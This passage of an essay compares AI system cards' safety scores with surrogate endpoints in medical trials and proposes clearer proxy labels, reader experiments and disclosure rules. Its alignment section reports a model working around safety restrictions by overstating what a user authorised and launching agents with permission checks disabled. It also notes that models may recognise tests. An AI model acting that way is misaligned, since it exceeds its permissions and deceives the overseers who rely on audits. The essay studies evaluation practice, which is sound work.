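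5. Does it limit its conclusion to what the score supports?
6. Does it plan to check the score against the outcome?

For every "yes", the reader should copy out the words that justify it. This guards against generous readings, since a passage remembered as discussing a test's limits may turn out to be only a few words long. A second person should answer the questions separately. Passages are easy to miss in a document of more than 200 pages, so the developer should have a chance to point out any that both readers missed.

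CONSORT-Surrogate requires only the first two facts in the abstract, so a system card's executive summary can omit the other four if a later chapter supplies them.

The table applies the questions to four entries from cards published between September and November 2026. The first covers a whole chapter of Anthropic's card, and the second covers a test description that Turner quotes from OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2. The last two cover executive summaries, and their lower four rows show only what a reader learns from the summary.

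| Question | RNA design test, Claude Mythos 5.1 (biology chapter) | EUREKA-Bench, GPT-6.2 (test description) | Harmless response rate, Claude Opus 5.5 (summary) | Behavioural audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 (summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the target? | Partly: help with new weapons, but no harm that someone could count | Partly: research relevant to threats | No | Partly: misaligned behaviour |
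| Calls it a proxy? | Yes, in other words | Yes | No | No |
| Gives a reason? | Yes, for choosing this test | Yes, for choosing this test | No | No |
| Cites validation or admits there is none? | No | No | No | No |
| Limits the conclusion? | Yes | Partly: calls the test exploratory | Partly: reports which topics got worse | Partly: ties the finding to the audit |
| Plans follow-up? | No | No | No | No |

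The two biology entries do much better than the others, partly because they come from longer passages. But a summary should also include the proxy label, and neither summary has it for these measures.

### Biology benchmarks

In the RNA design test, a model receives a set of RNA sequences with measured scores. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as highly as possible. Anthropic ran the test with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that had already given the task to 57 people working in biology and machine learning. Each model made eight attempts, with two hours for each. Dyno graded the results by the same rules it had used for people.

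Anthropic had two thresholds for a notable result: an average above three-quarters of the human participants, and an average above the best participant. Mythos 5.1 passed the first. In one attempt, it also beat the best participant at predicting scores.

The company explains that designing new sequences is an early step in many possible routes to a weapon. It calls the test an early, "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design such sequences. A reader learns why the test is relevant and that a high score is not conclusive. The entry would probably earn full credit under STREAM's criterion 1(i). Yet the chapter does not include a study of whether models with better scores bring anyone closer to a weapon, or say that such a study is lacking.

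The same chapter contains a small piece of evidence on that question. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to use the model to plan an attack and rated its help from 0 to 4. Mythos 5.1 had a higher median score than Mythos 5 for its RNA designs, but the biology experts who had tried both models rated the new one as equally or less helpful. Schultzberg's method needs data points like this one, which pair a change in the score with a change in something closer to the outcome. This one came from a handful of experts, who mostly worked with an earlier version of the model, so it cannot show that the test is invalid. If Anthropic collected both figures for every release in one table, readers could follow the evidence as it accumulated.

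The ratings also help readers see that high test scores don't mean a model can replace a specialist. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, against an expert average of 0.221, and passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on both longer virology tasks. The biology experts gave it a median rating of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time, and none of them has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic gave these ratings considerable weight when it judged the model to be below its threshold for new weapons, and it describes the automated tests as insufficient for that decision.

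Anthropic's most candid entry concerns a test of whether a model can get around DNA suppliers' screening. The company says it is "increasingly concerned" that the results are "not meaningful proxies" for whether the model's designs would work. Its automatic grader may reject some valid designs and pass others that would fail. Anthropic published the result anyway and plans to drop the test from future cards. It could first have an independent laboratory check the grader's accuracy on a set of harmless designs, since other developers may be relying on similar graders.

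An audit can also find simpler faults. In its summary of findings, Anthropic writes that every evaluation in the section used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier version without safety training, because refusals had lowered the results. It does not identify those scores, so a reader cannot tell which version scored 0.58 on the virology test. STREAM's criterion 3(i) requires a label showing the version used in each test.

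The biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that OpenAI used to assess each risk level from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which scores influenced the decision, as STREAM's criterion 1(ii) requires. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability.

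EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. Turner reports that OpenAI scores a method's accuracy separately from its novelty, which follows the principle of item 17a.1. OpenAI chose the test because scientific creativity could open unanticipated routes to dangerous research. That is a sensible reason to monitor creativity, but it makes the target outcome almost impossible to name. A more immediate target would help, such as whether biologists using the model develop more methods that work when someone else tries them.

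In two other tests in the same card, the gap between the test and the real-world outcome is smaller, or at least clearer. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. The answers come from real experiments, so a good score is direct evidence that the model can predict results of this kind, although 21 is a small sample. Another test uses a simulated laboratory and replaces dangerous organisms with harmless ones. Its description mentions both substitutions, so readers can easily see two reasons why the result might not carry over.

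Anthropic's November card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, includes another planning exercise for teams using the model. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Reporting the feasibility scores with the time estimate is good practice, because the estimate alone would suggest a large increase in risk. Mowshowitz agrees that the model belongs below the threshold for new weapons but objects that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have crossed it, a problem that a threshold set in advance would solve.

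### Refusal rates

Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 gives the result of its main refusal test as a "harmless response rate". Readers could take this as a measure of real-world harmlessness, a mistake that a proxy label should prevent. "Harmless" here means only that a grader judged a reply to a test request acceptable. A clearer, though clumsier, name would be "share of acceptable replies to harmful test requests".

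The summary is otherwise informative because it includes details that a single average would have hidden. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate fell slightly compared with Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Anthropic also reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests.

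According to the summary's next paragraph, which covers agents, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic says it ran these tests without the public product's extra safeguards. Readers need to know this because SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that the same model can refuse almost nothing or everything depending on its safeguards.

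What the summary lacks is any outcome. A reader learns that the model got slightly worse on illegal substances but not whether to worry about poisonings, addiction or drug dealing. These would call for different follow-up. One added sentence could fix the first two "no" entries in the table:

> This rate is a proxy metric for poisonings among people who make or take illegal drugs on the model's advice in the year after release.

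Anthropic has come close to this elsewhere. One sentence of its executive summary for Mythos 5.1 gives both a test result and the limits on what can be concluded from it. In the test, the model plans and runs an influence campaign. A variant without safety training scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people.

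A sceptic could object, with some merit, that it is convenient for a developer to call an alarming score "inconclusive". If simulated targets make a high score inconclusive, they make a low one inconclusive too, so the developer should apply the same caveat to reassuring results. An auditor can check this by comparing how the developer words good and bad results on the same test.

The dates of outside tests are also worth checking. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, reported its first findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. STREAM's criterion 6(iv) covers the time allowed for interpreting results before release. OpenAI had the main finding 18 days before release and acted on it, but four days would have left little time to respond to a surprise in the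 final report.

### Alignment tests

Alignment tests check for behaviour that a model's developers and users did not intend, such as deceiving a user or exceeding its instructions. Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through simulated scenarios. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit uses roughly 2,000 scenarios.

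Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports the audit under the heading "Safety". It first reports that the model has the best scores on the test of any model so far. The next sentence omits the test and states that the model "is much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions". If that finding rests on the audit, it would be more accurate to write that the model took such actions less often in simulated scenarios. The paragraph does mention that the scenarios are simulated and that the testing "still has limits", but it doesn't name any. It also reports that Anthropic has added scenarios modelled on real incidents, which should make the test more relevant to actual use.

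The Mythos 5.1 card's summary is more careful. Anthropic ties its finding to the audit, where the model did slightly worse than Opus 5. It also reports on its own staff's use of the model. In rare cases the model worked around safety restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. This evidence is closer to the outcome than any simulation, because the model was doing real work.

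The two kinds of evidence also differ in what they can detect. An audit can miss rare failures for the same reason a refusal test can. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.01% of responses. An audit of 2,000 scenarios, each giving the model one chance to misbehave at that rate, would miss the behaviour about four times in five. A real audit would probably detect it more often, because the scenarios are meant to provoke bad behaviour. But a good audit score is a separate finding from a low rate of misbehaviour in use, and a card needs to report both.

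In the same summary, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because disclosures of recent incidents, not the audit score, had made it less certain. That is the right response if the score is only a proxy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic takes this reason to doubt the audit seriously, but someone who reads only the launch page will miss it.

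The outside evaluator's summary in the Opus 5.5 card is a good example of a limited conclusion. METR (2026) tested how far the model might speed up AI research. It says it did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment, so readers cannot cite its involvement as proof that the model is aligned. It also discloses that it had ten business days of access, that the agreement was unpaid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

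Following up an alignment score may be easier than following up a biology score, because developers can observe their own models in daily use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour with a simulation of internal coding tasks. After three months of internal use, OpenAI could compare the observed rate with the predicted one, and repeat this for each new model. The card for GPT-6.2 has a change log, where a developer could publish such results without waiting for the next release. Comparing the predicted and actual changes between models would show whether the simulation reliably detects increases in misaligned behaviour.

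### One entry rewritten

The virology score for Mythos 5.1 is a good candidate for a full disclosure because Anthropic has published most of the facts. The current entry gives the score, the scores of two earlier models and the expert average. The version below adds the missing items. Its model version, time limit on the harm and planned study are invented.

> An early version of Claude Mythos 5.1, without safety training, scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.221. The score is a proxy for deaths and injuries, in the year after release, from known biological weapons that people with basic scientific training make with the model's help. We used a proxy because waiting for attacks would be unethical. We know of no study that compares changes in this score with changes in attacks or laboratory success. A 2025 trial of older models was too small to settle whether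 they help novices in the laboratory. We cannot tell from the score whether this model is more dangerous than the last. By June 2027 we will publish a laboratory trial of models with higher and lower scores.

A developer may be most reluctant to print the sentence about the last model, since system cards routinely compare each model with its predecessor. That sentence is also the easiest to defend here, because Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and a software update alone had moved its score by three points.

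Anthropic could fairly object to the planned trial because comparing several models would take more time and more participants than the 2025 trial did. Under item 22.3, the company could instead write that it has no plan to check the score and give the cost as its reason. Other developers use the same test, so they could also share the cost of one trial.

Length is a weaker objection. The entry has about 125 words, so writing one for each of the biology chapter's five automated evaluations would take roughly 625 words. That is about two pages in a card that already has more than 200 pages.

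## Whether a label changes how readers judge a result

The rewritten virology entry would take up about 125 words of a system card. Those words are worth printing only if they change how readers judge the score. The teams that developed the two surrogate checklists never tested this, but other researchers have run similar experiments with information about drugs.

### A choice between two cholesterol drugs

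In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) summarise the most direct test, a randomised trial they published two years earlier. They asked 2,944 US adults to choose between two drugs. One was approved because it lowered cholesterol, a surrogate endpoint, and the other because it reduced heart attacks.

One group received no explanation, a second read a neutral explanation that surrogate outcomes do not always translate into outcomes for patients, and a third read the same explanation plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks. Participants also said what they would do if their doctor recommended the cholesterol-lowering drug. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) reports the results for both questions.

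| Group | Chose the drug that reduced heart attacks | Would ask for it if their doctor recommended the other |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59% | 49% |
| Neutral explanation | 71% | 58% |
| Explanation with advice | 71% | 61% |

The explanation was only 23 words long, according to *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011). If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the 12-point gain runs from roughly 8 to 16 points. Adding advice made no visible difference to the choice, so a developer can probably describe the gap between a score and harm without telling readers what to do about it.

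According to the trial's registration in ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Testing the Effect of a Caution for Drugs Approved on Surrogate Outcomes*, the survey for the group without an explanation named only the surrogate outcome that each drug had improved. The extra 12 points therefore came from a sentence about what that outcome might fail to show. This supports labels that explain a measure's limits over labels that only name the measure.

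The same people also chose between two heartburn drugs, one new and one approved eight years earlier. A neutral explanation that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety raised the share who chose the older drug from 34% to 53%. The first result is less likely to be a fluke because a different explanation also changed a different choice, although both results came from a single survey.

The trial may overstate how much a label would affect readers of a system card. The choices were hypothetical, and participants could choose a better drug, whereas someone reading a model's refusal rate rarely has the option of a second model proven to cause less harm. Even with the explanation, 29% did not choose the drug that reduced heart attacks, and a smaller share chose it when the question said a doctor had recommended the other drug.

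Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* also reports that 39% of participants started out believing, wrongly, that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. Readers of a system card may likewise assume that a company releases a model only if its tests have shown it to be safe, and one sentence beside a score may not change that belief.

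### When there is no better drug to choose

A more recent study, Cherla's *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, did not offer an alternative. In May 2025, it asked 1,105 US adults to imagine being a woman with lung cancer who had already tried two treatments. In her situation, 10% of people survive five years. Participants saw a table of the benefits and risks of a new drug, Zenova, and said whether they would take it. They then read one of five statements about a weakness in the evidence and answered again.

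For 212 of them, the statement was that Zenova had only been shown to shrink tumours and that it was unknown whether the drug "improves how patients feel or how long they live". The share likely to take the drug fell from 67.9% to 53.3%, the largest drop for any of the five statements.

Part of that drop may come from asking the same question twice. The published odds ratio implies that about 40 people went from likely to take the drug to unlikely, and nine went the other way. Nothing in the statement favours the drug, so those nine probably changed their answers for other reasons. They were 13% of the 68 people who had first said they were unlikely to take it. If 13% of the other 144 also changed their answers for other reasons, that would account for 19 of the 40. Subtracting the nine who went the other way leaves 10 people, or about 5 of the 14.6 percentage points. The study had no group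 that answered twice without reading a statement, so nobody can check this estimate.

It is also unclear whether the participants' decisions improved. In the cholesterol trial, one drug had better evidence, but a person with advanced lung cancer can reasonably take a drug that might not work. The participants' view of the cancer drug changed less than their willingness to take it. Before the statement, 37.2% were certain that the drug would work well, compared with 32.0% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

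Cherla also excluded 382 of the 1,584 people who started the survey because they finished it too quickly. This is a common way to remove careless answers, but it means the results describe people who took the time to read, which many readers of an AI company's launch post will not do.

Three further trials from the same university could settle some of these questions. The first had 3,184 participants and tested combinations of statements. Tundra Space's *Communicating Multiple Uncertainties Associated With the Benefits and Risks* lists it as completed in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public yet. The second would give 3,000 current or former cancer patients the Zenova scenario, with the control group that the first study lacked. Tundra Space's *Uncertainty About the Benefits of New Cancer Drugs and Patients' Treatment Preferences* gives its planned dates as July to October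 2026, but in August listed it as not yet recruiting.

### Better warnings or better data

The third trial is designed to test whether patients need a clearer description of the surrogate or data on the target outcome. Tundra Space's *Patients' Expectations About the Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs* describes a plan for 3,000 patients to read one of three descriptions of progression-free survival, with or without figures for overall survival. One description is just the term itself, and another is "the length of time until a test showed the cancer grew, spread, or worsened". The main question is whether the survival figures make patients' expectations more accurate. This trial, too, had not started recruiting as of its last update in July.

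An older experiment suggests that outcome data can help readers a lot. Schwartz and Woloshin designed the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table showing how many people benefit and how many suffer side effects with and without a drug. In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with the box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements. This 37-point gain is about three times the gain from explaining surrogates, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different drugs and questions. Schwartz and Woloshin declare their shares in Informulary, a company they founded, as a conflict of interest.

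AI developers cannot copy the box for most safety scores because they have no figures for harm with and without the model. A label can only warn readers that those figures are missing. If a developer completes a follow-up study of the kind item 22.3 covers, it should print the result beside the score. This may help readers more than any improvement to the warning.

### How doctors read a disclosure

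System cards also have expert readers, who might need less help or make better use of it. *Physician Interpretation of Data of Uncertain Clinical Utility*, by Boudewyns, O'Donoghue and colleagues, reports three parallel experiments with 1,531 US doctors, all cancer specialists or primary care doctors who prescribe cancer drugs. Each doctor saw a two-page sales leaflet for an invented drug, with a chart of preliminary results. Most also saw a caption explaining the limits of the data, while a control group saw the chart without it. The doctors then marked as true or false a statement that the data clearly translated into clinical benefit, which was false.

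| Chart | Correct without a caption | Correct with a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Results for subgroups of patients | 37.1% | 44.6% |
| Survival curve | 31.0% | 43.6% |
| Bars for several endpoints | 50.0% | 51.9% |

Only the gain for the survival curve was statistically significant. Its caption was also the only one to state explicitly that nobody could yet conclude that the drug improved survival. Boudewyns and colleagues suggest that such direct wording may work better than a list of limitations or a general call for caution.

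That reading is sensible, but the experiments were too small to establish it. Each control group had about 100 doctors, and a simple 95% interval around each of the three gains includes 12 points. The average gain, weighted by precision, is about 7 points, with an interval from about 1 to 14. The captions may all have had similar, modest effects.

In all three experiments, the captions did not change how beneficial the doctors thought the drug would be. A doctor could therefore answer the question about the data correctly and still have the same impression of the drug. Similarly, readers of a system card could learn that a refusal rate is a proxy and still think the model is safe.

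Some of the doctors also saw a general warning above the chart that the information was "of uncertain clinical utility". In the experiment with bars, 11.8% of doctors who saw both the warning and the caption rated the evidence as strong, compared with 22.2% of those who saw only the caption. Neither figure differed reliably from the control group's 17.3%.

Favourable wording can also sway experts. Schwartz and Woloshin cite numerous studies in which doctors as well as patients overestimated a drug's benefit because they saw only the relative reduction in risk. For example, an advertisement said the cholesterol drug Lipitor cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half", which was a fall from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years. Journal articles can mislead too. The abstracts of two trials described the antipsychotic Abilify as "well tolerated", although 25% of patients on the drug developed severe restlessness,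 compared with 4% on placebo. Favourable sentences earlier in a paragraph may therefore weaken the effect of an honest label at the end.

### Disclosures that readers misunderstood

Craven (2026), in *Study*, describes a disclosure that seems to have failed. Luke Chen and colleagues showed 1,597 cancer survivors a disclaimer that a drug lacked full approval and that its conditional approval could end at short notice. The disclaimer came from a US bill that would create a new kind of conditional approval. Even so, 55.8% believed the drug had gone through extensive testing for efficacy, and only 11.7% believed it had not. Most (58.3%) expected it to control their cancer.

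The survey had no comparison group without the disclaimer, so the disclaimer may have helped a little. Its wording probably contributed to the poor result, because it described the drug's legal status but not the evidence. Readers had to know already that conditional approval means weaker proof. Like "conditionally approved", the term "proxy metric" is informative only to people who know what it implies.

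Plainer wording helps readers understand a disclosure, though perhaps not enough. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Disclosures on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* (2022) describes an experiment with a mock website for a cancer drug. One version of the disclosure used technical language from the drug's label for doctors, such as "response rate" and "verification of clinical benefit". The other explained that the drug had returned blood counts to normal, but "we currently do not know" if it helps people live longer or feel better. In preliminary results, the plain version improved understanding, but understanding was low overall.

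The agency then planned to test which of the plain disclosure's three parts matter: the basis for approval, what remains unknown, and the trials still under way. These parts correspond closely to items 1b.1, 6a.2 and 22.3 of CONSORT-Surrogate, so the results could help developers decide what to keep in a short label.

The measure itself also needs explaining. The FDA's *Completed Research Projects* summarises focus groups with 36 cancer survivors and 36 other adults. Few knew terms such as "progression-free survival", and even after reading definitions they tended to think every endpoint was some version of living longer. In two later experiments on television advertisements, disclosures reduced such mistakes. Readers of system cards could similarly assume that every safety score measures whether fewer people get hurt.

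### Where the reader meets the score

A label can't help readers who never see it, and warnings about drugs often don't reach the public. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) found in *New cancer drug approvals* that the FDA told clinicians about fewer than half of the important uncertainties in cancer drug trials. Companies' websites omit more. In a sample of 26 websites for drugs with accelerated approval, seven did not disclose this basis for approval, and only nine of the other 19 mentioned that more research was needed to confirm the findings.

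AI test results take a similar route, from a 200-page system card to a launch post and then to a news story. FDA research suggests that linking to the card from the launch post is not enough. In four experiments with very short online messages about drugs, such as sponsored search results, few participants clicked the link to the risk information when they first saw the message. Participants were more likely to recognise the drug's main risk if the message itself included it.

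However, when the researchers told participants to pay attention to the message, those who had already seen a risk in it were less likely to click for more. A label in a launch post might likewise satisfy some readers who would otherwise have opened the system card. That drawback seems acceptable, because most readers of the post would probably never have opened the card.

Size and repetition also affect what people remember. In the FDA's experiments on television advertisements, people were better at noticing and remembering larger on-screen text. In another experiment, 616 people with seasonal allergies saw an advertisement once, twice or four times within an hour. Those who saw it more often remembered more of the risks, but memory was poor even after four viewings. It is therefore reasonable to print a label in the launch post, the executive summary and the relevant chapter, but readers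 may still forget it.

Readers also weigh the label against more exciting claims. When the FDA tested the phrase "#1 Prescribed", a drug without it needed to be at least 1.23% more effective to be chosen over a drug with it. An announcement that a model has the best alignment score so far may influence readers in a similar way, because a ranking is easier to grasp than a caveat about validity.

The placement of a label in a system card may well matter more than its wording, but these studies do not prove it. The FDA's website experiment varied both the wording and the prominence of the disclosure, yet its preliminary summary gives a result only for wording.

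### An experiment with a system card

All of these experiments concern drugs. People may be more sceptical of AI companies than of drug regulators, or they may find a refusal rate harder to interpret than a cholesterol level. A developer, journal or safety institute could find out by showing people the same excerpt from a launch post with different labels. The excerpt would report that a new model refused 92% of harmful test requests, up from 86%. The full label could be as short as the explanation in the cholesterol trial:

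> This score measures refusals in a test. We do not know whether a higher score means that fewer people will come to harm.

Each reader would see one of four versions at random:

| Version | What the reader sees | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| A | The score alone | How many readers misread an unlabelled score |
| B | The score, called a "proxy metric" | Whether the term is enough |
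| C | The score with the 23-word label | Whether describing the gap helps |
| D | The score, with the same label behind a link | Whether placement matters |

The researchers would first ask readers to rate how safe the new model seems from 0 to 10, because the doctors' overall impressions did not change even when their understanding did. They would then ask whether the result shows that the new model will lead to less harm or more harm, or whether the reader cannot tell, which is the correct answer.

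A reader who distrusts every number would also choose "cannot tell". To detect this, every reader should judge a second result that supports a conclusion, such as a large randomised comparison in which users of the new version committed less confirmed fraud. A good label would increase correct answers about the refusal rate without reducing correct answers about fraud. If readers trusted both results less, the label would only have made them more distrustful in general.

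The cholesterol trial provides a starting point for the sample size. Detecting a rise in correct answers from 59% to 71%, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false positive, requires:

readers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.71 × 0.29) ÷ 0.12² ≈ 244

About 250 readers per group would therefore be enough for one comparison. Comparing version C with each of the other three would take about 330 per group, after correcting for the extra chances of a false positive. Cherla recruited 1,105 people in six days, so a study of this size would be quick to run with members of the public.

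Experts would be harder to study. If they gained only 7 points from a label, as the doctors did on average, and started from 40% correct, the study would need about 780 people per group. Few organisations could recruit that many journalists, officials or corporate buyers of AI. A smaller study could compare only versions A and C, or several organisations could pool their participants.

The main analysis should include people who rush through the survey, since they resemble the readers of a launch post. A separate analysis of careful readers would show whether the label fails because people misunderstand it or because they skip it. A correct survey answer is only a proxy for a better decision, so the researchers should also bring some participants back a week later and ask them to choose between two models, one with a better refusal rate and one with less confirmed harm.

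If version C did better than A and D, developers would have good reason to put the label in the launch post. If B did as well as C, the term alone would be enough, but the experience with "conditionally approved" makes that unlikely. If no version helped, fuller disclosure could still be useful to auditors and researchers, but developers could not rely on it to correct the public's impression of a model.

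## Getting developers to disclose

A label could improve readers' judgement only if developers included it. Medical journals have asked trial authors to follow reporting checklists since the 1990s, with modest results.

### What trial authors disclosed without a checklist

*Inconsistent reporting of surrogate outcomes in randomised clinical trials* (la Cour, Brok and Gøtzsche, 2010) gives the best count from before the surrogate extensions. It covers 626 randomised trials published in six leading general medical journals in 2005 and 2006, of which 109 had a surrogate as the primary outcome. Of those 109 reports, 62 made clear that the outcome was a surrogate, and 38 (35% of the 109) also discussed its validity. Readers of the other 47 had to work out for themselves that the outcome was a surrogate.

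The standard for adequate reporting was lenient. To show how few words it takes, la Cour and colleagues quote a trial report that called the thickness of an artery wall in the neck "a validated surrogate end point for coronary artery disease and cardiovascular risk". They recorded what authors wrote about validity but did not check the validation methods behind it, so the 35% is the share of authors who addressed validity at all.

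Commercially funded trials passed more often (45%) than the rest (30%), although the researchers had expected the opposite. Reports that recommended the new treatment passed less often (21%) than those that did not (about 40%). Either difference could be due to chance. If the second is real, it would matter more for AI, because a system card almost always accompanies a model that the developer has already decided to release.

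In 2010, la Cour and colleagues suggested adding guidance on surrogates to CONSORT, but it wasn't published until 14 years later. *Completeness in reporting of surrogate primary endpoints in Randomised Controlled Trials* (Manyara, Dhayalan and colleagues, 2022) is a protocol for a larger count. It covers the same six journals from 2017 to mid-2022, plus two that often publish protocols. The team planned to draw 100 protocols and 100 reports at random from the trials with a surrogate primary outcome, and to grade each item as adequately, inadequately or not reported. One purpose was to provide a baseline for judging the extensions later. No published study seems to have made that comparison since the extensions came out in 2024.

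There is some reason for pessimism. Manyara and colleagues acknowledge that many journals endorse the main CONSORT checklist but very few endorse its extensions.

### What endorsement by journals achieved

More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, endorsement typically means a line in the instructions to authors that supports, recommends or requires the checklist.

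The review of 16,604 trials found more complete reporting in journals that endorse CONSORT, but only five of the 25 improvements were statistically significant at the strict 1% level it used (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*). The largest of these for a single item was in describing allocation concealment, which means hiding the next treatment assignment from whoever enrols patients. Papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of papers in other journals did so, that ratio would imply 54% in endorsing journals, and nearly half would still not describe it adequately.

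Three of the five reviewers belonged to the group that runs CONSORT, yet they concluded that reporting remained below standard and that journals were not sending authors a clear message.

Some journals go further and make authors submit a completed checklist. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) compared such checklists with the published papers for 12 randomly chosen trials. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension that had been available for years, but none of their authors had used it. Of the other six papers, only one matched its checklist on all six items examined. In one mismatch, the authors claimed to have explained how they concealed the allocation, but the paper said only that someone had picked a card "blindly".

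Twelve trials are too few for a precise estimate. Even if 39% of authors normally used the right extension, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in six. But finding none is a bad sign for the surrogate checklists, which are also extensions. Blanco and colleagues suspect that a completed form falsely reassures editors and reviewers, who then don't check the paper against it.

Asking peer reviewers to check reporting did not help either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two randomised trials with 421 manuscripts. For some manuscripts, journals asked reviewers to check whether authors had adequately reported specific items. For the rest, they followed their usual practice. The published articles were no more complete when reviewers had been asked to check.

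This evidence suggests that a recommendation, a form and a reminder are each weak on their own. A developer should get little credit for merely declaring its support for a reporting standard.

### Who can refuse

Trial authors face stronger pressure to disclose when someone can refuse them something they need. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told its member journals to consider a trial for publication only if the investigators registered it before enrolling patients. Investigators who miss that deadline can't fix the problem during revision, as they could with a forgotten checklist item.

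Ethics committees have a different kind of power because they see a trial's protocol before the trial starts, and they keep it. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* used protocols approved by committees in Switzerland, Britain, Germany and Canada to look for trials that never appeared in a registry or journal, which nobody could do from published reports alone.

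| Who applies pressure in medicine | What they can withhold | Closest counterpart for AI | Why the counterpart is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Publication | Conferences and public leaderboards | Developers publish system cards on their own websites |
| Ethics committees | Permission to start | Outside evaluators | They see only what the developer shows them |
| Funders | Money for the trial | Large customers, including governments | They usually buy a finished product and never see the test plan |
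| Registries | The registration that journals require | A public list of test plans | No publisher or buyer insists on it |
| Regulators | Approval to sell | The EU's AI Office and US state authorities | Developers can release a model without their approval |

Large customers may be the most underused means of getting developers to disclose. A health service or ministry that buys access to a model could require a proxy entry for every safety score in the bid. This requirement would not need a new law, and the developer would have a commercial reason to comply. But the buyer would need someone able to understand the entries, because the experience of medical journals suggests that a form changes little if nobody reads it.

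### What the law requires

By late 2026, three sets of rules covered what developers of the most capable models must report about their tests.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | What developers must report about evaluations | Evidence that a score predicts harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to meet duties that began in August 2025, which the European Commission can enforce from August 2026 | Methods, results and reasons for accepting the risk, in a report to the AI Office | Not required, but tests must have "external validity" |
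| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, in public | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California, after amendments | Not required |

The EU code comes closest to item 6a.2. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model that describes how they ran and scored their evaluations, how they elicited the model's full capabilities, and what conditions would invalidate their case for accepting the risk. The code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.

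This covers the gap between the test and the model's behaviour, but not the gap between that behaviour and harm. A developer could satisfy the code by showing that its refusal test closely resembles real requests, without any evidence that fewer people get hurt when the refusal rate rises. The full report also goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. The AI Office could ask for the missing sentence when it reads these reports, much as an ethics committee sends questions back to investigators.

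California's law makes the disclosures public and lets developers put them in a system card. It does not specify how to justify a test, but it defines a catastrophic risk partly by its result, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An investigator could count such incidents, so the law already supplies a target outcome for the tests it covers. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might break this rule by presenting a quiz score as proof that its model could not contribute to such an incident, but probably not by publishing the score without comment.

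New York's legislature originally passed a stricter recording duty, which would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. Even the original version would have made tests repeatable without ensuring that they were valid.

None of the three requires a developer to state whether anyone has validated a score against harm. Adding that duty would take one sentence, and developers could lawfully answer "no evidence." California's law also encourages developers to follow industry best practice, but doesn't require it. If several large developers published validation statements, regulators could cite them as best practice.

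### Voluntary standards and outside readers

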